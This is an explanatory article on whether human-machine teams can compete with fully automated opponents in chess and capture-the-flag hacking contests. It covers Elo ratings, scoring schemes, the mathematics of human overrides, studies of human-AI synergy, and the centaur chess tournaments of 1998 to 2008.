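# Human-Machine Teams Against Automated Opponents in Chess and Hacking Contests

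## Chess engines, hacking contests and the teams that enter them

In a human-machine team, people and computer programs work towards the same result. Such teams have played competitive chess since the late 1990s, and they now also enter hacking contests, where the task is to break into software, protect it, or both. Some of their opponents are programs that choose every move or launch every attack without human approval. Can a team that keeps people in its decisions still compete against such programs?

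The evidence on that question comes from chess and hacking contests. Chess has the longer and cleaner record, with exact results that cover a period when people with computers beat computers alone and a later one when they no longer did. The hacking record runs from the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest between fully automatic systems, to live events in 2026 where people, AI agents and mixtures of the two share a scoreboard. Interpreting either record takes some knowledge of how the contests work and how they are scored.

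### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Its two main parts are search and evaluation. The search generates the legal moves in a position, then the opponent's replies, then the replies to those. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to some 900 positions, and three moves by each side to more than 700 million. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth, and the evaluation function gives each position there a score, often in fractions of a pawn. The engine works back from those scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome.

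A chess engine can skip most of the tree of possible moves by using alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has established that move A keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then examines move B, and the first reply it considers wins a rook for the opponent. That reply is enough to make B worse than A, so the engine skips the other replies to B. If the engine tries the most promising moves first, pruning lets it search up to about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

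Programmers used to write the evaluation function by hand, assigning points for features such as pawns and a safe king. Stockfish, a free engine that has dominated engine championships since 2020, now evaluates positions with a neural network that its developers train on hundreds of billions of positions. Engines are still improving. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18 in the developers' tests.

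### Ratings, draws and clocks

Those points belong to the Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, meaning the average number of points per game. For player A with rating $R_A$ against player B with rating $R_B$, the usual formula is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

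When a player rated 2800 meets one rated 2600, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 points per game, which is about 76 points from 100 games. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a table based on a slightly different curve, but its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) give the same 0.76 for any gap from 198 to 206 points. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

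A win counts 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so an expected score of 0.76 does not show how often the stronger player wins. A player who wins 76 games in 100 and loses 24 has that score, and so does one who wins 52 and draws 48. This matters a good deal when both sides are very strong. When AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, played 100 games against Stockfish 8 from the starting position in 2017, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That makes 64 points, which FIDE's table converts into a lead of only about 100 rating points. A side can be clearly better than its opponent and still lead by a modest margin, and a match of a few games will often fail to reveal a small advantage.

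Elo ratings are also comparable only within a pool of players who have met one another. One list of engines rates Stockfish at about 3650, while the highest rating any person has reached in standard chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The Elo formula predicts that the engine would score 99 points out of 100 with that lead. Stockfish is undoubtedly stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain because its rating comes from games against other engines and Carlsen's from games against people, which makes the prediction an extrapolation.

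A time control is the rule that fixes how long each player may think. FIDE's *Glossary of Terms in the Laws of Chess* gives as examples 40 moves in 90 minutes, or all the moves in 30 minutes with 30 seconds added per move. Games with at least an hour per player count as standard chess, those with ten minutes or less as blitz, and those in between as rapid. When a person works with an engine, the time spent reading its output and choosing a move comes out of the same allowance as the engine's calculation.

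### 1997

People could once beat the best chess machines without help. That period is conventionally said to have ended in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue was designed for the slow time control of championship chess, which Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes as no faster than three minutes a move. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. At those speeds, Deep Blue would examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, while Kasparov would examine 360.

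Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996 by 4–2. In the rematch he won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3.5–2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, this was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

One decisive game is weak evidence of who was stronger overall, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out. The paper puts the year engines really overtook the best humans at 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and the top human rating was 2851. These ratings also come from separate pools, so 2006 is approximate too. It is safest to treat 1997 as the point from which people needed a machine's help to compete with the best machines, while allowing that an unaided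 champion still had a chance for some years afterwards.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

In hacking contests, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might ask for a user name, set aside room for 64 characters, and copy in whatever arrives without checking the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and may overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next. Security people call this a buffer overflow.

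An exploit is an input, or a small program that sends one, built to take advantage of the flaw. Here it would be a name whose surplus characters replace that address with one the attacker chooses. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, in this case a line of code that rejects names longer than 64 characters. The patched program must still work for ordinary users. Switching the program off would also stop the attack, but contest organizers design the rules to make that a losing strategy.

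The hacking contests are called capture the flag, or CTF. Organisers write programs with deliberate vulnerabilities and place a secret string of text, the flag, in each one. A team can read the flag only by exploiting the vulnerability or otherwise solving the problem. The team then submits the flag for a computer to check, so no judge is needed.

### Two kinds of hacking contest

In a puzzle contest, which players call "jeopardy" style, each challenge is independent of the others. A team downloads some files or connects to a server, finds the flag, and then chooses its next challenge. Teams cannot damage the servers that others are using, so they don't interfere with each other. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the usual categories: attacks on running programs, attacks on websites, analysis of compiled code,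 flawed cryptography, digital forensics, and miscellaneous challenges. These contests commonly last 24 to 48 hours.

A team's score is the sum of the points for the challenges it has solved, but organisers set those points in different ways. Some fix a value for each challenge in advance. Some lower the value as time passes or give a bonus to the first team to finish. Many base the value on how many teams have solved the challenge by the end, so a challenge that every team solves is worth little. Under that last rule, a team's total depends partly on which other teams entered, and totals from different events are hard to compare. The number of challenges solved is usually safer to compare, although it depends on how hard the organisers made them.

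In an attack-defence contest, the teams attack each other. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, describe the usual format, drawing on twenty years with the Berlin team ENOFLAG. Every team receives an identical copy of a machine running about eight vulnerable services. Each team must find the flaws, patch them on its own copy, and exploit them on everyone else's. The organisers plant new flags in each round, so a team has to keep running its exploits against all the others for around eight hours, which nobody can do by hand. Even an all-human team writes the attack once and leaves a script to repeat it, so some automation was part of this format long before AI agents arrived.

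Scoring has to reward both halves of the job. One concrete scheme appears in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents:

- 100 points for a flag that needs an ordinary user's access, and 200 for one that needs full control of the machine
- 13 points for each round in which a service works and its flags are intact
- minus 5 for a round in which the service is down or faulty, and minus 10 if its flags are missing or altered

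A team earns 104 points for keeping one service healthy for eight rounds, slightly more than it earns for capturing a user flag. A faulty patch that breaks the service for six rounds loses the team 108 points, counting both the penalty and the points it would have earned. Patching in haste can therefore lose more points than it saves, but the team's flags stay exposed while it waits for a careful review.

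*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 15-minute matches between AI agents in which a side could earn up to 300 points for captured flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available. In a match that short, a person has little time to read a proposed patch, let alone discuss it. In a puzzle contest, pausing to do so delays the team and may lose it a first-solve bonus, but no opponent uses the delay to break in.

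### Four kinds of entrant

What separates one entrant from another, in chess and hacking alike, is who makes the decisions while the contest is running.

| Entrant | Who decides | In chess | In a hacking contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | People | A grandmaster at the board | A team that uses no AI |
| People directing machines | People, who set machines to work and choose what to do with the results | A centaur: one or more players who consult engines and decide each move | A mixed team: people with AI agents working for them |
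| A machine with a person approving | The machine proposes, and a person accepts or refuses | An operator who plays the engine's choice unless there is a reason to refuse it | An agent that writes a patch and waits for permission to install it |
| Machines alone | The machine | An engine in an engine tournament | A cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and repairs flaws by itself, or an autonomous agent, a language model that pursues a task with tools and no human direction |

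No hacker works without software, so "people alone" in hacking contests means people whose tools only carry out their commands. Such entrants are becoming rare at the top, and Schneider and colleagues judge that a team without AI now has a very small chance of winning. "Machines alone" refers only to the contest itself, since people build every machine, and IBM hired grandmasters to advise on Deep Blue before the 1997 match.

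A person can shift from directing to approving in the middle of a game. A centaur who plays the engine's first choice forty times in a row has in practice become an approver, and how much that person adds to the engine is an empirical question. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, meaning that no action takes effect until a person chooses or approves it. A mixed team may drop this requirement for part of its work, for instance by letting its agents submit flags without approval.

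A single event can include several of these kinds. In August 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. In two of them he had help from an older version of Rybka. In the other two he had no help, but played White and started with an extra pawn. Stockfish was a machine alone throughout, while Nakamura was first a person directing a machine and then a person alone. Stockfish won 3–1 overall, but that score combines two games played under each set of conditions.

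*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 teams that made valid submissions in the standard track of the 2025 student hacking contest at Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW). All had the same 16 puzzle challenges and ten days to work on them. The paper classes 17 teams as human-in-the-loop, three as hybrid and two as autonomous. The human-in-the-loop teams talked to a language model and ran the tools themselves, while the hybrid teams gave their agents more freedom and stepped in mainly when an agent got stuck. Both groups count as people directing machines. The autonomous teams could start, watch or stop their agents but not help them. Nobody competed without a machine, because the rules required teams to use a language model to find every flag. The paper has no separate category for teams in which a person only approves what the machine does.

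Teams could also change how they worked from one challenge to the next. Xi and colleagues could classify them only because the organisers required conversation logs and records of each agent's actions, and gave no points for a correct flag submitted without them. An ordinary scoreboard doesn't include these records. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a system that enters several autonomous agents in a live public contest through one account, keeps their progress separate, and submits at most one correct answer per challenge, so that other players see a single team.

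## How to measure what a person adds to a machine

A scoreboard gives a team's result, and logs like those the CSAW organisers required can show who made its decisions. To find out how much the people contributed, one also has to know what their machine would have scored without them. The human contribution is the difference:

$$C = T - M$$

Here $T$ is the team's result and $M$ is the result of the same machine playing alone under the same conditions, which means the same opponents, clock and hardware. If $C$ is negative, the machine would have done better without the person. Synergy is a stricter standard, because it also involves $H$, the result of the person alone. A team has synergy when

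$$T > \max(H, M)$$

Many researchers use a weaker standard, human augmentation, which requires only $T > H$.

### Three baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss a study that measured all three results. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in another, and some saw an AI system's prediction before they answered.

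| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

The machine-alone column shows that people on the hotel-review team made the AI's answers worse. Without that column, the team would look like a success, because people did 14 points better with the AI than without it. The person-alone column shows whether people would do better without the machine. If the bird team had scored 78%, people would still have added 5 points to the machine's score, but they would have scored higher without it.

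The same thing can happen in chess, where a team may beat every human opponent and still be weaker than its own engine. Suppose a person rated 2700 works with an engine rated 3000, and together they play at 2900. In a tournament where everyone else is rated 2700 and plays without an engine, the team should score about 0.76 points a game by the Elo formula, probably enough to win. The engine alone would score about 0.85. The person therefore lowers the team's expected score by 0.09 points a game, but the tournament table doesn't show this.

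Real events often lack a baseline too. In Nakamura's match against Stockfish, for example, Rybka never played Stockfish alone, so the two games he played with Rybka's help don't measure what he added.

### The option of accepting the machine's choice

*Cyborg periods*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a stage at which machines overtake people and the human contribution becomes "negligible to negative", and it lists chess as an example. One could argue that the contribution can't be negative, because the person sees the engine's move and is free to play it. Someone who always does so will score exactly what the engine scores, so $C$ is zero, and people depart from the engine's moves only by choice.

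The argument is valid for the best rule the person could follow. One possible rule is "always accept", so the best rule can't do worse than that. But $T$ measures the rule the person actually follows. People override the machine because they believe they are right, and if they are wrong often enough, the team does worse than the machine would alone.

Delay can also push a person's contribution below zero, even if they always accept the machine's choices. The effect is small in slow chess, because the engine can keep calculating while its partner thinks. It can be large in an attack-defence contest, where a person who takes ten minutes to approve a sound patch gives opponents ten extra minutes to steal flags.

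A person's contribution is measured against the team's own machine, but in a contest the team faces somebody else's, which may have more computing power. If the opponent runs the same engine on hardware worth an extra 50 rating points, a team that always accepts its engine's move should score about 0.43 points a game. A person who adds 0.03 points a game has made a real contribution, but the team still loses more than it wins. Whoever pays for the team might reasonably ask whether spending the same money on hardware would have added more strength.

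### The arithmetic of overrides

How good does a person have to be for overrides to help? Take someone who catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its good decisions. Assume that each override turns a bad decision into a good one or a good one into a bad one. For 1,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on the quality of the machine:

| | Machine errs in 10% of decisions | Machine errs in 1% of decisions |
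|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the person catches | 60 | 6 |
| Good decisions the person rejects | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 57% | 11% |
| Errors by the team | 85 | 53.5 |

The person is equally skilled in both columns. Their overrides remove 15 errors per 1,000 decisions with the weaker machine but add 43.5 with the better one, because the better machine leaves few errors to correct and many more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

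In general, let $e$ be the machine's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors that the person detects, and $w$ the share of its good decisions that the person wrongly rejects. The share of overrides that are right is

$$P = \frac{ed}{ed + (1-e)w}$$

With equal stakes, overrides help when $P$ is above one half. That happens when the machine's error rate is above the break-even rate

$$e^* = \frac{w}{d + w}$$

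For the person in the example, this threshold is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Once the machine errs less often than that, the person does harm if they keep overriding it in the same way.

A real person might adapt to a more accurate machine by becoming more selective. If the machine errs in 1% of decisions, someone who still catches 60% of the errors must wrongly reject no more than about one good decision in 165 to break even. Probably few people could become that selective without also missing more errors. If developers remove the obvious errors first, those that remain will also be harder for a person to spot, and $d$ will fall.

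Unequal stakes can rescue the person. Let $G$ be the gain from correcting an error and $L$ the loss from rejecting a good decision. Overrides now help on average when

$$edG > (1-e)wL$$

and the break-even error rate becomes $wL/(dG + wL)$. With the 1% machine, the person in the example is worth having if correcting an error gains more than 8.25 times what a wrong rejection loses. For a single decision, the person should override if the probability that the machine is wrong exceeds $L/(G+L)$. That is one half when the stakes are equal, but only 10% when $G$ is nine times $L$.

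Some chess moves matter much more than others. Playing the engine's second choice may worsen the position by only a few hundredths of a pawn, while avoiding a blunder may save a whole point. A player who rejects many good moves can still help by avoiding blunders, provided the replacements for the good moves are nearly as good.

In the CAIBench scoring scheme for attack-defence contests, a team loses 108 points when a faulty patch breaks a service for six rounds. Suppose the team also loses 10 points whenever a reviewer delays a sound patch by wrongly rejecting it. Over 1,000 patches, a reviewer with the same 60% and 5% rates would save 648 points and lose 495, a net gain of 153, even though only 11% of the rejections were right. If each delay lost 15 points, the reviewer would lose more than they saved.

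Reviewing also has a cost when the person changes nothing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to have a person check an item that software has read from a document. If the software is right with probability $q$, an error costs $L$, a review costs $k$, and an error remains after review with probability $r$, then review pays when

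$$q < 1 - r - \frac{k}{L}$$

In the example with the 10% machine, $q$ is 0.90 and $r$ is 0.085, so review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.5% of what an error costs. With the 1% machine, $q$ is 0.99 and $r$ is 0.0535, so review wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free.

### Knowing when to override

Confidence that is justified in general can be far too high when the machine disagrees, so feeling sure is not enough reason to override it. Suppose a person answers questions with two possible answers, feels 90% sure each time, and is right 90% of the time. The machine is right 99% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. In 1,000 cases they disagree about 108 times. The person is right in nine of those, or about 8%, and the machine is right in the other 99.

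Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result along these lines for questions with two answers. They assume that every agent is calibrated, meaning that things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time, and that a fixed rule combines the agents' probabilities into one answer. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent must in effect always follow the same agent, except that it may defer to another agent who is completely certain.

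The rule "always accept the machine's choice" has this guarantee. A person who overrides the machine when strongly but not perfectly confident loses the guarantee, although the team may still do better in the situation it actually faces. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions behind successful collaborations: the agents judge independently, and somebody has learned from past results where each agent does better.

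People find it hard to judge when to follow an AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

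On average, the AI erred in 23% of cases, and people caught roughly 45% of those errors and wrongly rejected roughly 18% of the correct answers. With these averages, the override formula gives a break-even error rate of about 28%. The AI's error rate was below that, so the average override was slightly harmful. This is a rough calculation across very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

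Berger and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to simulate a different way of organising the team. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the benefit of accepting its correct answers outweighed the harm of accepting its wrong ones. The method needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, which would matter a good deal in a timed contest.

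*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. It also found that most of the judges made overrides no better than random ones.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones. The better judges paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as substance abuse. Chess offers less room for this kind of advantage because the engine is given the whole position, though a player may know something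 useful about the opponent.

### Maia and Leela, a simulated centaur

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) used chess programs to test whether a team can learn which of its members to trust in a given position. The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, where centaurs did well, inspired the study, but its experiments used a neural network called Maia in place of the human player.

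Maia is a chess program trained only on games between people, to choose the moves people would. It matches human moves a little over half the time. The version in the experiments plays at a rating of about 1900, which is strong for an amateur but below master level. Its partner, Leela, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that learned only by playing against itself. Both chose their moves without searching ahead. They played against Stockfish.

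The team played any move that Maia and Leela agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. Since the two players stayed the same, any difference between teams' results came from the manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein defined synergy as a higher expected score than either player would achieve alone. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours from each of 500 opening positions.

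They built several kinds of manager:

- The random manager picked either move with equal probability.
- The expert manager was a second copy of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and picked the one it preferred.
- The trained manager was a neural network that saw the position but not the two moves, so it had to judge which player was more reliable there. The researchers taught it by taking positions in which the players disagreed and playing the game out after each move. They then used the two results to train the next version of the manager.
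- The oracle could run the opponent's own program. It simulated the rest of the game after each move and picked the one that led to the better result.

No real competitor could use the oracle, because it needs a perfect model of the opponent. Its purpose was to show how much a better choice between the two moves could achieve.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and they played a weak setting of Stockfish:

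| Player or team | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with the random manager | Between the two |
| Team with the expert manager, looking one move deep | 0.4775 |
| Team with the expert manager, best result at greater depth | 0.501 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.799 |

The trained manager's team scored 0.144 points a game more than Maia alone, a gain of about 100 rating points by the Elo formula. The manager produced this gain only by choosing well between two weak players.

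The expert's greater chess knowledge helped surprisingly little. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert suffered from a "curse of knowledge". It evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would. A move that is best for a very strong player may lead to a position that a weaker one mishandles.

At its greatest depth, the Stockfish that served as the expert manager could have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, so anyone who had such an expert would do far better to let it play alone. The expert's team counts as having synergy only because the definition compares the team with Maia and Leela and not with the manager. The trained manager provides cleaner evidence, since nobody had trained it to play chess.

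Shoresh and Loewenstein then examined what the trained manager had learned. It gave more attention to pieces under attack than to others, so it had learned something about the game. They found no sign that it was predicting the two players' moves. They also compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using features such as the number of pieces and the freedom of the king. No single feature explained much of the difference. A large network using only these features scored 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same player every time. If real centaurs are similar, a rule of thumb such as "trust the person in endgames" is unlikely to be enough.

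The unequal teams more closely resemble a person working with a modern engine. The researchers kept Maia the same and used three successively stronger versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. When the gap between Maia and Leela was smallest, the expert and the trained manager both still produced synergy, and the expert did better. Neither produced synergy at the two larger gaps.

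The oracle still achieved substantial gains in the most unequal team, even though it rarely chose Maia's move. Apparently a few of the weaker player's moves were very valuable, but the realistic managers failed to identify them. This is the override problem again, since opportunities for a correct override become rarer and harder to recognise as the stronger partner improves.

It is unclear how far this applies to people. Maia imitates an amateur's choice of move, but it can't have the engine examine a line, think longer about a critical position, or learn its partner's habits. A person in a real centaur team can do all of these, so the experiments may understate what a skilled person adds. On the other hand, the trained managers learned from a great many games with the same pair of players and the same opponent. Few people get that much practice with an engine before a new version replaces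 it.

### Experiments with real people

The broadest evidence on real people comes from outside chess. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

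On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The average team therefore showed augmentation but no synergy, like the hotel-review team.

The combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. The override arithmetic gives another reason to expect this pattern, because a weaker machine leaves more errors for a person to correct.

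The average effect was negative when teams had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the positive average came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance. Choosing a chess move resembles the first kind of task, and writing an exploit is arguably closer to the second. But results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages can't be used to predict how teams would do at either. The review also left out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone.

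These figures describe the AI systems of 2020 to 2023. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss when it considered only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that most had given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

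Average synergy was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17), though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No single experiment varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The possible effect of feedback still matters for contests because serious chess players, unlike the typical participant in these experiments, get results after every game and can study their mistakes.

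Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53).

Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, so about nine in ten can't show whether the person added anything. In those 171, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The paper presents this as a lead for future experiments, because the studies with a division of labour may also have differed in other ways.

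## Centaur chess from 1998 to 2008

The first centaur matches had no machine-alone baseline either. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov proposed that grandmasters play with a computer at hand, a format he called advanced chess. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running a chess engine and an hour for all his moves.

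The Independent reported that the six-game match ended 3–3, with two wins each. Kasparov then won a blitz play-off. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributes the difference to the engines, which caught both players' tactical mistakes and so cancelled his advantage in calculation. He may well be right, but ten games are too few to establish it.

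Matches between players with the same equipment were not always close. In 1999 Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 at León. They had identical computers and could choose among four engines, according to Speelman (1999), in *Chess*, a newspaper column. Anand was extremely quick with chess software, while Karpov reportedly preferred to study games from a printout. Anand was also the stronger player by then, so we can't tell from the score how much his skill with the computer contributed.

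Both sides at León were centaurs, so the matches tested which person made better use of a machine. They couldn't show whether either team would have beaten its own engine. Anand won the next two events as well, and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002. According to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003), the León grandmasters were playing without computers again by 2003.

### The freestyle tournaments

In freestyle chess, centaurs and engines could enter the same tournament. After a small blitz event in August 2004, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored a much larger one in 2005 with the German magazine *Computerschach und Spiele* (CSS). They held it on Playchess, an internet server run by the chess software company ChessBase. Seven more PAL/CSS tournaments followed, the last in April 2008.

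Players could consult engines, books, databases, friends or grandmasters. ChessBase's *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005) set out three stages for the first event:

- A qualifier of seven rounds, with 25 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move
- A main tournament of eight rounds, with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, where titled players and leading computer teams joined the qualifiers
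- Knock-out matches of four games each for the top eight, at the same 60-minute time control

The first two stages used the Swiss system, in which each round pairs players with similar scores. Entry cost 25 euros but was free for grandmasters and international masters, the two highest titles in chess. The winner received $10,000. Later events had a prize fund of $16,000, with $8,000 for the winner. They usually ended with a final in which the top ten all played each other.

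With 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, each side has 75 minutes for a 60-move game, an average of 75 seconds a move for both the engines' calculation and the team's decision. The organisers lengthened the time control for the third event to give people more time to analyse, and some tournaments in the series allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

### Hydra's early exit

The favourites in 2005 were two versions of Hydra, an engine that ran on special chess hardware and that the PAL Group itself was developing. Neither reached the quarter-finals. According to the team's own description in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), one version ran on 16 processors with no human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8, and the other ran on 32 processors with human help and scored 4.

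The two entries differed in too many ways to show what people added to Hydra. The larger one had twice as many processors and new software that the team had installed two days before the event and had not fully tested. A half-point difference is also well within the range of luck. An entrant that draws half its games and has equal chances in the rest will average 4 points out of 8, with a standard deviation of one point.

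After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that titled players with computers were in general much stronger than far superior hardware without human help, because they made up six of the eight teams there. But only 11 of the 43 players in the main tournament came from the qualifier, and the other 32 (74%) were titled players and invited computer teams. If most of those 32 were titled players, they would have taken about six of the eight places even without an advantage.

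The games are better evidence because they show a weakness that a person could exploit. One quarter-finalist, Dieb Fritz, was a fast four-processor server that played without human intervention. It played the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. By move 17 of one game, Dieb Fritz had fixed two central pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until the bad bishop mattered, and won on move 47. Dieter Steinwender, who annotated the game for ChessBase, thought that no computer could have planned that far ahead.

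### How ZackS chose its moves

An anonymous entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, a full point ahead of the field both times. Luck is a poor explanation for its whole run. An average entrant that draws half its games would score 6.5 or more in the main tournament about 1% of the time, so one of the 43 entrants might well do so by luck, but ZackS had already stood out by winning the qualifier, and it went on to win three knock-out matches.

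ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. Many spectators suspected that a famous grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that the team was two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers.

Cramton was a school sports coach with a US rating of 1685, and Stephen was a database administrator rated 1381, both far below master level. However, Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with engines on the Playchess server, so he was highly experienced at running chess programs.

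The team's own account appears in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Its main engines were Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, with Junior 7 and Gambit Tiger as occasional extras. The men also had a database of opening moves and tablebases, which give perfect play for endings with very few pieces. They usually chose a move as follows:

1. They picked candidate moves, typically three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them.
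2. They divided the work, each examining different lines.
3. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' judgements, mainly Shredder's and Fritz's.
4. They weighed those judgements using what they knew about how each engine evaluated that type of position.

Cramton and Stephen also thought they could get past the horizon effect, the tendency of an engine to miss what happens just beyond the depth of its search. One way to do this is for a person to choose a promising line, play it forward on the screen, and start a new search from there. If an engine can search 16 moves deep, counting both sides' moves, and the person steps forward ten moves before restarting it, the new search will reach 26 moves deep along that line.

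Stephen's notes on the third game of the final show that the people also chose the opening and judged how well prepared their opponent was. The first two games had been draws. Dobrov had prepared well against the team's usual opening in the first, so for the third they switched to a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 Stephen avoided his normal move because he expected Dobrov to answer the alternative with the reply Stephen had studied most, which Dobrov did. When Dobrov began to spend two or three minutes on each move, the team inferred that he was out of his preparation.

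On move 16, ZackS pushed a pawn towards Dobrov's king. Opening books listed the position as acceptable for Black, usually after a quieter bishop move, but Stephen had found the pawn push in a correspondence game several months before. ZackS now had two minutes more than at the start, because each move added seconds to the clock, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. Stephen thought Black might already be lost in practice by move 18.

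Cramton and Stephen overrode the engines most clearly on move 23. Nearly all the engines recommended a small move with the rook's pawn, but the pair moved their queen, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They played the engines' pawn move on the next turn. Four moves after the override, Fritz rated Black's position slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine would have rated White's position as winning. Dobrov resigned on move 58.

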